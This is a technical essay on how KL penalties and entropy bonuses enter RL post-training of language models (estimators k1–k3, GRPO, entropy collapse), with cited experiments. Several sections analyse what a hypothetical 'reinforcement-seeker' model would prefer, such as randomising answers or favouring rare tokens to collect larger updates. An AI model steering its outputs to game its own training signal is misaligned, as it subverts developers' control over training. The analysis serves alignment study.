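K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Unlike the log-ratio, K3 is never negative. It therefore lowers the reward for a response that the policy writes less often than the reference model does, whereas the log-ratio raises it. At π = (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), the log-ratio adds 1.25 to A's reward and K3 subtracts 1.25. Under K3 the penalised rewards of A, B and C are −0.25, 2.00 and 1.07. Their average is still 1.08, but A now has a strongly negative advantage, and the update makes A rarer even though the policy already writes it far less often than the reference model does.

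*A Comedy of Estimators* describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with K3 deducted from the reward. Training collapsed, partly or completely, at every β tried from 0.05 to 1. It was stable when the log-ratio was deducted instead. The paper attributes the collapse to the bias and noise of the K3 version. The three-response calculation is not from the paper, but it shows one way the bias could make itself worse. K3 behaves better in a penalty added to the loss, where the requirements are different.

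So two pieces of code can both take closeness into account in the update and still push the same response in opposite directions. A reinforcement-seeker would have to know which one its developers used.

### What a reinforcement-seeker would prefer

The score ranks C first, B second and A last under every policy. The penalised reward instead ranks responses by π*(y)/π(y), which is larger the less often the policy produces a response relative to π*. Tang and colleagues write the advantage as β times the log of this ratio, plus a term that is the same for all responses. In the last row of the first table, the policy produces A about half as often as π* does and C about four times as often, so A ranks first and C last.

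A score-seeker would choose C in all four rows. A reinforcement-seeker that took the policy's current probabilities as given would choose C in the first two rows and A in the last. Tang and colleagues do not discuss what a model might want, so this step from advantages to choices is an inference from the theorem.

The reversed order can arise if β rises during training, as it could under Ziegler and colleagues' controller. The best policy for β = 0.5 writes C 59% of the time. If β then went up to 1, the penalised rewards of that policy's responses would be 2.93, 1.93 and −0.07, the reverse order of their scores. Noise can also carry a policy past the optimum, whereas a policy that followed the exact gradient in small steps from the reference model would approach π* and stop. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, simulated training with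 100 possible responses and found that the policy settled at some distance from π*. The distance shrank as they used more samples for each update.

At the exact optimum, a reinforcement-seeker has no preference among responses. Every response earns 1.524, so every advantage is zero and no response would be reinforced more than another. A score-seeker in the same position would still prefer C to A by 3 points. Tang and colleagues proved that all responses earn the same amount at the optimum, which implies that an agent that cares only about reinforcement would be indifferent.

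Such an agent still could not choose carelessly. In rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but a player who always plays rock will soon meet an opponent who always plays paper. Here the penalty changes with the agent's policy, much as the opponent's play does. If the agent always wrote A because A was as good as anything else, its probability of writing A would become 1, and the penalised reward of A would fall from 1.52 to 0.64. An agent that sees a penalised reward of 2.25 for A in the last row and decides always to write it would also end up with 0.64, because the 2.25 applies only to a policy that writes A a fifth of the time.

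Closeness to the reference model therefore belongs to a distribution, and no single response has it. What a response has is a log-ratio, and the log-ratio of the same text changes with how likely the policy was to write something else. A policy that always gives the same response has a probability of 1 for it, so it pays the response's full improbability under the reference model:

penalised reward of always writing y = r(y) − β log[1/π_ref(y)]

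This comes to 0.64 for A, 0.76 for B and −0.61 for C. All three are below the 1.32 that the untrained model gets by varying its answers, and at most about half of the 1.52 available at the optimum. To get the most reinforcement over many attempts, an agent would have to randomise its answers in the proportions of π*.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general version of this for a finite set of actions. If the reference model gives every action some probability, then the best policy does too, so it cannot settle on a single action. The proof does not quantify the benefit of this randomness, which can be negligible. Always writing y falls short of the optimum by −β log π*(y), which for C at β = 0.1 is less than a hundred-millionth of a point. A reinforcement-seeker and a score-seeker would then behave almost identically, because the score differences are so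 large compared with β.

The KL penalty for always giving the same answer tends to grow with the answer's length. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.6. The whole answer then has a log-probability of about −102 nats, so at β = 0.05 a policy that always wrote that answer would lose about 5.1 points of reward. The policy could avoid much of that deduction by varying its wording, if the reward model scored the variants equally well.

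An agent might instead judge closeness by how likely the reference model would be to write each response, but this covers only part of the penalty. Adding the reference model's log-probability to the score, with β = 1, gives the same three totals as before, 0.64, 0.76 and −0.61, so the agent would write B every time. This calculation leaves out the agent's own entropy, the same omission that led the simpler version of Sequence Tutor to always pick the single best note. The agent therefore needs some sense of how predictable it has become, as well as a general sense of what its earlier self would have written.

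A language model can meet this condition without its own source of randomness, because its responses are sampled and will vary as long as its probabilities stay spread out. Training can make keeping them spread out a habit. The condition is harder to meet for a model that reasons its way to the one best answer each time, because this reasoning concentrates probability on a single response. These conclusions about agents all come from the formula and the three-response example, not from observations of trained models.

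### Paying now for divergence later

So far each response has counted as one action, but a response is a sequence of tokens, and an early token can lead to a passage where the policy and the reference model differ. Deducting the KL penalty from the reward penalizes the early token for that later difference as well as for its own log-ratio.

Tang and Munos derive this from the KL divergence of the whole response. The direction in which that divergence increases fastest is

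∇KL = E[Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ∇ log π(yₜ)]

where ℓₜ is the log-ratio of token t and T is the last position. Each token's push depends on its own log-ratio and on all the later ones. The earlier log-ratios drop out because the choice at t cannot change them, so including them would add only noise. PPO with undiscounted returns has the same structure without any special provision, since every reward in a token's return already contains a deduction.

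Suppose an answer can open with either prose or a table, and the policy and the reference model both give each opening a probability of 0.5. The log-ratio of either opening is then zero. After a prose opening, the two models give the same probabilities to everything that follows. After a table opening, there are two possible continuations. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75, so the log-ratio of the continuation averages 0.55 nats under the policy. If all the answers have the same score and β is 1, the table opening has an average advantage of −0.27 and the prose opening one of +0.27, so training makes tables rarer.

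A method that penalised each token only for its own log-ratio would correct the continuation but not the choice of opening. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient, because it leaves out each token's effect on later tokens. To test the difference, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, minimising only the KL divergence. Versions that penalised tokens for later divergence brought the two models together faster than the best version that did not. The models began far apart, so later divergence mattered more than it would in a run that stays near its reference model.

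Tang and colleagues add that one can replace each later log-ratio with its average over the tokens the policy might have written at that position. This keeps the average gradient the same and reduces the noise. This version also shows that a reinforcement-seeker choosing an opening would have to estimate how far its behavior after that opening has moved from the reference model's, averaged over possible continuations. The opening in the example is as ordinary as its alternative, so an agent that looked only at how normal the next few words sounded would have no reason to avoid it.

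## The KL penalty as a separate term in the loss

Many recipes for training models to reason use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. The algorithm has no value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and the code compares each score with the others:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

In GRPO, if four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and each token is assigned the advantage of its answer. This calculation does not include the KL penalty. According to the GRPO guide for verl, an open-source training library, the algorithm adds the KL divergence to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

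The loss is the quantity that the training software minimises. The formula in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* has, with one update per batch, the same gradient as this one:

loss for a token = −A × log π(token) + β × KL estimate

The software differentiates both terms with respect to the weights. The first term gives the ordinary policy gradient, and the second gives the derivative of the KL estimate, which often differs from the gradient of the KL divergence.

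### Three estimators and their gradients

John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in a 2020 blog post. For one sampled token, with π and π_ref standing for the two models' probabilities of that token, they are:

k1 = log(π/π_ref)

k2 = ½ [log(π/π_ref)]²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

k1 is the log-ratio, and k3 is the estimator written K3 in the previous section. Both average to the KL divergence over many samples from the policy, while k2 is slightly off. GRPO uses k3 because it estimates the divergence well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, object that accuracy is the wrong criterion for a loss, because the update uses only the estimator's derivative.

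The trouble comes from the product rule. The average of an estimator k depends on the weights in two ways, so its gradient has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The first part comes from changes in each token's k, and the second from changes in how often the policy writes each token. Differentiating k in the loss produces only the first part, while subtracting k from the reward produces only the second. When k is the log-ratio, the first part averages to zero, so subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the right gradient, but differentiating it in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero.

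| Estimator in the loss | Gradient for a sampled token | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇log π | Zero |
| k2 | log(π/π_ref) ∇log π | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k3 | (1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) |

The reference model's log-probability is a constant, so it drops out of k1's gradient. The gradient then pushes every sampled token's log-probability down equally, and these pushes cancel on average, leaving only noise. k2 is the only one of the three estimators whose average differs from the KL divergence, but its derivative is the intended gradient for each token. It still omits a token's effect on later divergence, which subtracting the penalty from the reward would include.

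With k3, the two models change places:

−E[(π_ref/π) ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

KL(π_ref‖π) averages over what the reference model would write. It is large when the policy has nearly stopped writing something that the reference model often writes, and it responds only weakly when the policy starts writing something new. The usual KL penalty has the opposite emphasis. Both divergences are zero only when the two models match, so k3 in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference model. For whole responses, k3's gradient corresponds less closely to that of KL(π_ref‖π), because k3 compares the models' next-token probabilities after text that the policy wrote. Tang and Munos point out that the result is not a gradient, or even a partial gradient, of any divergence between whole responses.

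They also call the pull "incidental", and a variant of the estimator shows why. The expression π_ref/π − 1 averages to zero under the policy, so one can multiply it by any number λ without changing the average of the estimate:

log(π/π_ref) + λ(π_ref/π − 1)

In the loss, however, the average gradient is λ times that of KL(π_ref‖π). λ = 1 gives k3, and λ = 0 gives k1, whose average gradient is zero. All of k3's restraining effect therefore comes from a correction that Schulman added to reduce noise. Tang and Munos consider this a bug.

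A small change in the code fixes it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, multiply k3 by π divided by a frozen copy of its own current value. This factor equals 1, but it has a derivative, and that derivative supplies the missing second part of the gradient:

k3 + (1 − π_ref/π) = log(π/π_ref)

The coefficient on ∇log π is then the log-ratio, as with k2. The verl library offers a similar fix. According to its *Config Explanation*, adding a plus sign to an estimator's name keeps that estimator's value for logging but uses the gradient of k2.

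### A deduction that cannot exceed β

Liu and colleagues show that one can rewrite any of these loss terms as a coefficient on ∇log π, which is the role the advantage has in the policy gradient. In the loss, k3 therefore acts as an extra advantage for each token:

extra advantage = β(π_ref/π − 1)

Suppose the four-token response from the first worked example has an advantage of 0.50 before any penalty, and β is 0.05. With k3 in the loss, the effective advantages of its tokens are 0.475, 0.475, 0.5125 and 0.5. Each value depends only on that token's probabilities. If the code deducts the log-ratios from the reward instead, the advantages are 0.442, 0.476, 0.511 and 0.5, because each token's advantage also includes the log-ratios of the tokens after it.

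These differences are small because the two models nearly agree. When the models disagree strongly, the two kinds of deduction differ greatly. The table gives each deduction as a multiple of β, where a negative value is a bonus. For k1, it counts only the token's own log-ratio.

| Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
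| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 13.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −3.91 | −49 |

The ratio π_ref/π cannot fall below zero, so the deduction from k3 cannot exceed β. A token that the reference model would write once in a million attempts gets about the same deduction as one it would write once in a hundred. The deduction from the log-ratio has no such limit. Liu and colleagues expect the limit to matter most late in training, when the policy often gives its preferred tokens much higher probability than the reference model does.

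In the last row, k3 is the stronger of the two. The policy now almost never writes a token that the reference model writes half the time, and k3 gives that token a bonus of 49β when it does come up. The result is a large push in an occasional sample, and Liu and colleagues warn that such pushes can destabilise training.

Because it follows a different divergence, k3 in the loss also leads to a different best policy. Tang and Munos give the formula for the policy that maximises E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π):

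π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three possible responses and β = 1, λ is 4.016, and the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.23, 0.14 and 0.62. The best policy under the standard objective writes C with a probability of only 0.12. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.30 nats, compared with 2.2 nats for the policy that k3 produces. The k3 policy scores 0.79 on the standard objective, less than the untrained model's 1.32. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and β is far higher than usual, but it shows how much two penalties with the same β can differ.

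### Experiments with the estimators

Experiments confirm that k1 in the loss does not restrain the policy. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with k1 in the loss on 7,300 problems, using eight responses per problem and a β of 0.5. The training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. Tang and Munos simulated a policy with 100 possible responses that followed only the gradient of k1 in the loss. It drifted further from its target over time, as expected from random pushes.

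The noise can also make training unstable. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each run used the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with five responses per problem and β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen became unstable at β = 1 and at one smaller value, which the paper gives as 0.3 in one place and 0.1 in another. With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β.

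| Configuration | One update per batch | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |

The asynchronous runs imitate large-scale training, in which the policy keeps changing while older copies of it generate responses. None of the four configurations gives an exact gradient in that case. Qwen2.5-7B was again trained on MATH, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. β was only 0.005. Training without a penalty was unstable, and adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it. So k3 can be useful in the loss even though its gradient follows the wrong divergence.

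Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward gave better results. After 250 steps of the ordinary runs at β = 0.05, its relative gains over k3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Qwen gained more outside mathematics and Llama gained more within it, so the results do not show that the correct gradient mainly helps a model to generalise. They also do not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the two configurations also differ in whether later divergence counts against a token and whether the token's deduction is capped, and the same β does not make them equally strong. During training, entropy was lower with k1 in the reward and KL(π_ref‖π) was lower with k3 in the loss, but neither explained the gap in performance.

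The researchers also tested k3 with a corrected gradient. They put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the gradient, and trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1. This version did better than k3 in the loss alone and had the best results outside mathematics, but k1 in the reward remained the best on mathematics.

Liu and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between k2 and k3 in the loss. Neither penalizes a token for later divergence, so the difference lies in the coefficient. With k2, the model's probabilities stayed closer to those of the reference model than with k3, its entropy was slightly higher, and its rewards and response lengths varied less. This is consistent with the weaker pull toward the reference model expected from k3. But β was 0.5, which is 500 times verl's default of 0.001, so the comparison is weak evidence about runs with a light penalty.

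Tang and Munos tested such a run by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH at β = 0.001 and plotting its reward against its divergence from the reference model. Using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient produced similar curves. At low divergence the ratio π_ref/π stays near 1, where the coefficients of k2 and k3 almost agree. Using k1 in the loss did worst, reaching a given reward only at a higher divergence. In their imitation experiment, where the two models started far apart, the correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 reduced it only a little. They suspect that long reinforcement learning runs could also move the model far enough from the reference for the choice to matter, but they did not test this.

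*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, concludes that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the estimator wrong, and advises developers to put the penalty in the reward until libraries fix the error. That advice can fail in GRPO, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. When they subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO normalised the scores, training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried, the largest with 30 billion parameters.

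They attribute the collapse to the normalisation. When every response in a group is right, the scores are equal, and every advantage would be zero if the penalty were not deducted from the rewards. The deduction makes the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size of an advantage. β cancels in the division, so a coefficient of 0.001 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1. The runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* did not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why putting the penalty in the reward worked there.

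Yao and colleagues instead normalise the scores first, then reduce each token's advantage by β times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. On the largest model, this raised the share of AIME 2024 competition problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 51% with k3 in the loss to 64%. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share from 47% to 41%.

Zhang and Ba argue that when reasoning is long and scores are reliable, each token should be penalised only for its own divergence, not for divergence later in the response. On seven question-answering tests with a search engine, a method called WARP, which penalises whole responses, averaged 10.6%, while GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways too, so this comparison can't settle the dispute. Zhang and Ba also found that KL(π_ref‖π), the divergence that k3 follows, worked better than the usual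 one when they computed both mostly from the models' full next-token probabilities. It averaged 42.3% against 36.4%, although a form of entropy regularisation closed the gap. Following KL(π_ref‖π) may therefore not be a bad way to train, even if the code does it by mistake.

### What each agent would have reason to care about

When the k3 penalty is in the loss, the return contains only the score. An agent that pursues reward or return would then behave like a score-seeker, even though the penalty still changes the weights. Only a reinforcement-seeker would have a reason to account for the penalty.

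| How the code uses the penalty | In the score? | In the return? | In the average push on the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 deducted from the reward | No | Yes | Yes, including later divergence |
| k1 in the loss | No | No | No |
| k2 in the loss | No | No | Yes, for each token separately |
| k3 in the loss | No | No | Yes, for each token separately, with a deduction of at most β |

The placement of the KL penalty also affects how much the reinforcement-seeker should care about it. Suppose it can write a right answer either in the reference model's usual style or in an unusual style, where each of 1,000 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.5. Both versions score 1, and β is 0.001. If the code deducts log-ratios from the reward, the unusual version loses 0.5 points, half the reward for a right answer. If the code uses k3 in the loss, each token of the unusual version loses about 0.0004 from its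 advantage. The reinforcement-seeker would have a strong reason to choose the usual style when the penalty is in the reward, and almost none when it is in the loss.

The k3 term matters more when the scores in a group do not differ. If every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, and the KL term supplies the whole update for that prompt. On such prompts, a reinforcement-seeker would favour tokens that the policy writes less often than the reference model does. A token with a policy probability of 0.0001 and a reference probability of 0.5 earns a bonus of about 5 at β = 0.001, more than a right answer usually earns. The reinforcement-seeker could not collect such large bonuses for long, because the bonus shrinks as the policy writes the token more often and reaches zero when the policy writes it half the time.

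In verl, these differences depend on three settings, one that adds the penalty to the loss, one that deducts it from the reward, and one that selects the estimator. The prompt and the grader may not reveal which settings the developers chose. A β above zero does not show that training favours staying close to the reference model, because with k1 in the loss the average pull towards that model is zero at any β. A reinforcement-seeker would gain nothing by staying close in such a run.

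## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus, like a KL penalty, can be added to the reward or to the loss. The model can earn the bonus through what it writes only if the bonus is part of the reward.

### Entropy in the reward and in the loss

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the bonus is part of the reward. A sampled action earns

reward = r − α log π

The bonus is larger for actions the policy was less likely to take. Suppose a policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and α is 1. The bonus is 0.11 for writing the common token and 2.30 for the rare one. The average bonus is 0.33, which is the policy's entropy.

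PPO and A3C, the algorithm that Mnih and colleagues introduced, put the bonus in the loss. The code computes the entropy H of the whole next-token distribution and differentiates it. For a token v with logit z, this gives

change in z ∝ −α π(v) [log π(v) + H]

Under this formula, the bonus raises the logit of every token whose probability is below e^(−H) and lowers the logit of every token above that threshold, which is 0.72 in the example. At α = 1 and a step size of 1, the common token's logit falls by 0.198 and the rare token's logit rises by the same amount, regardless of which token the policy sampled.

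For a single token, putting the entropy bonus in the reward has the same average effect as putting it in the loss. With the bonus in the reward and the average bonus as the baseline, the common token's logit falls by 0.022 when the policy samples that token and by 1.78 when it samples the rare one. Weighted by the tokens' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these changes average 0.198, the same as with the bonus in the loss. The update from the loss is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which token was sampled.

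Over a whole response, an entropy bonus in the reward has a different effect from one in the loss. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives the gradient of a full response's entropy and shows that each token's contribution depends on the log-probabilities of that token and all later ones. A bonus in the reward therefore credits an early token for leading to passages where the policy is uncertain. The usual entropy term in the loss omits this effect, just as a per-token KL term omits later divergence.

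*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows how the entropy reward can affect learning in simulated control tasks. In the simplest task, an agent moves along a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 points per step until it reaches the end. With α at 0.2, an agent that acts randomly receives an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, so each step brings a net gain of about 0.09 that stops when the agent finishes. An agent trained with this fixed α hardly ever learned to finish.

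In another task, a two-legged robot was supposed to walk forward. At one stage of training, it did the splits and stayed on the ground until the time limit of 1,600 steps, collecting entropy rewards throughout. Keeping entropy in the loss but removing it from the reward avoided both problems.

### The entropy bonus inside a KL penalty

Because KL divergence includes the policy's negative entropy, a KL penalty of weight β already contains an entropy bonus of weight β. The rest of the penalty rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) noted the resemblance between KL penalties and entropy regularisation. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) explains that a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution is an entropy bonus plus a constant, so an entropy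 bonus for a language model is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every token equal probability.

If developers use both terms, entropy has a total weight of α + β, while the reference model's log-probability still has a weight of β. The derivation of the best policy goes through as before and gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(y)/(α+β))

*FERPO* (2026) derives the same expression for a method in which the reference is the policy that generated the data. In the earlier example with three possible responses, which score 1, 2 and 4, the bonus changes the best policy as follows:

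| Weights | A | B | C | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| β = 1, α = 0 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.30 |
| β = 1, α = 1 | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.206 | 0.53 |
| β = 0, α = 1 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 | 3.52 |

Adding the bonus raises the probability of C, the response that the reference model rarely writes, from 11.9% to 20.6%. At the new optimum, the score favours C over A by 3.00 points and the entropy bonus favours it by another 0.62, while the KL penalty favours A by 3.62. If the policy had concentrated almost entirely on B, the bonus and the penalty would instead agree, since both would favour the other two responses. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the KL penalty has zero gradient and the bonus immediately moves the policy away from the reference model.

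When all responses have the same score, the best policy is a flattened copy of the reference model. This can make a language model produce mostly nonsense. Suppose that at some position the reference model gives one sensible token a probability of 0.999 and splits the remaining 0.001 equally among 100,000 nonsense tokens. If α equals β, the formula takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. The sensible token's probability falls to about 9%, and the nonsense tokens together get the other 91%. If α is a tenth of β, the sensible token keeps more than 99%.

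Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, nevertheless argue for weighting entropy separately. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, a model trained on the standard objective, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, produces the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A larger β would restore some variety but also keep the model closer to the reference, whereas a separate entropy weight can restore variety without that added constraint.

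Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences with a total entropy weight twice the weight on the reference model, which corresponds to α = β here. Its short stories had more varied characters than those of a conventionally trained model, and the text stayed mostly fluent. When they instead raised the conventional model's sampling temperature to 1.4, it produced many strings that were not words. The training loss compares pairs of responses from a dataset and never computes entropy over the whole vocabulary, which may be why nonsense tokens did not dominate the entropy-weighted model's output. They also note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller.

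### Collapse and explosion

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers tends to lower entropy, sometimes so far that the model writes nearly the same answer every time. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The responses in each group became alike and received similar scores, which gave GRPO little training signal.

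Rewarding right answers mostly concentrates the distribution, because a policy mostly samples tokens it already favours. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, show that raising the probability of a favoured token lowers entropy, while raising that of a rare token increases it. Lowering a token's probability has the opposite effect in each case. In their experiments, entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on right answers and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

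In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) also identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with α at −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The lower α was, the more overconfident the model became and the less its probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But entropy was a poor predictor of accuracy. Its rank correlation with performance during training was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

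The workable range for an entropy bonus's coefficient, α, can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with α at 0.005, and its entropy exploded at step 40. The distribution over the first token of an answer became nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and the answers became largely meaningless strings. Entropy did not explode with α at 0.001.

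A rough calculation shows why a factor of five can matter. Suppose there are 100,000 nonsense tokens, and writing any one of them at some position would lower the expected score by 0.05. If the score and the entropy term carry equal weight at every token and training reaches a balance between them, each nonsense token is exp(−0.05/α) times as probable as the sensible one. At α = 0.001, the nonsense tokens are negligible even in total. At α = 0.005, they are together 4.5 times as probable as the sensible token, so the policy writes the sensible token only 18% of the time. Once an answer contains some nonsense, adding more lowers the expected score even less. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that early uncertainty sets off a chain reaction through the rest of a long answer.

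Verma concludes from two runs of the search agent that a bonus applied equally to all tokens has no stable setting. A coefficient that balances the pressure towards collapse at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400. Verma's conclusion is probably too sweeping, since a coefficient of 0.001 was stable for Jiang and colleagues. But Shen found that a fixed coefficient of 0.002 worked only for about 175 steps, after which entropy began to fluctuate wildly.

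Entropy can rise sharply even without an entropy bonus. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the KL penalty and raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, so that rare tokens in good answers can gain probability faster. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that DAPO prevented entropy collapse in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but caused entropy to surge between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy stayed high and volatile while accuracy stopped improving. Most of the increase came from responses with negative advantages. Lowering the probability of an answer that the policy favours spreads that probability over the alternatives, one of the effects Hao and colleagues describe.

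### Repairing the bonus

Shen offers a theory of why the bonus helps in games and robotics but does little for language models. Low entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, so a collapsed policy stops learning. A bonus can prevent this, but it also biases the policy away from the best responses. The bound on the loss from this bias is

α × log(number of possible responses / number of best responses)

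With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, answers of up to 3,072 tokens and α at 0.002, this upper limit is about 71 points if only a handful of responses are optimal, while a right answer is worth 1 point. A limit that loose can't show that the bonus will do harm. Better evidence comes from a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, in which the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

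Shen's remedy, called AEnt, computes entropy only over the policy's more probable tokens and adjusts α during training. In one experiment it ignored the bottom third of the vocabulary, raised α when entropy fell below 0.15 and lowered it when entropy rose above 0.24. The baselines were GRPO with no bonus and GRPO with an ordinary one. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the scores were:

| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | No bonus | Ordinary bonus | AEnt |
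|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |

These scores come from the checkpoint in each run that did best on the tests themselves, which may inflate the results for all three methods. In a separate comparison, AEnt with a fixed α scored about as well but produced longer answers with repeated reasoning. The similar scores suggest that the accuracy gain came from the smaller set of tokens. But removing a third of a 100,000-token vocabulary lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.5 to 11.1 nats, so vocabulary size is unlikely to fully explain the gain.

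SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is more selective. At each position, it measures entropy over only the smallest set of tokens that covers a chosen share of the probability. It then keeps only the positions with the highest entropy, which are often words such as "then" that direct the reasoning, and penalises the squared difference between the entropy at those positions and its value at the start of training. Unlike a pure bonus, this penalty pushes entropy down when it is above the starting value.

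Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, put entropy into the advantage instead. For each sampled token they add

min(α H, |A|/2)

where H is the entropy at that position, and the code treats it as a constant. With α at 0.4 and an entropy of 1 nat, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. The cap ensures that the sign never changes. In their experiments, this raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts.

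The term rewards the policy for what it wrote at an uncertain position, not for staying uncertain. When the answer is right, the larger update makes the policy more confident at that position. Cheng and colleagues intend this, and expect the extra advantage to shrink as confidence grows. Hao and colleagues object that the term also magnifies any change in entropy already under way, and they measured a faster entropy collapse than with plain GRPO.

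Jiang and colleagues tested these approaches together on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their baseline was Dr. GRPO, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Accuracy of single answers | Accuracy of majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary bonus | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| Entropy in the advantage | 43.5% | 46.4% |
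| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |

SIREN's advantage in majority votes comes partly from two competition tests of 30 problems each, where it solved two more problems than the next best method. Its advantage for single answers is smaller but is based on many more samples. An ordinary entropy bonus added 0.3 points here, close to the 0.2 and 0.9 in Shen's experiments.

With gains this small, many recipes for reasoning models leave the bonus out. Shen notes that neither GRPO nor DAPO includes one, and *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the benefits in earlier studies as minimal or ambiguous. Verma trained the final search agent with α at zero and used Clip-Cov, which blocks updates on the 0.02% of tokens where high probability and high advantage most strongly coincide. The agent's entropy declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 instead of collapsing.

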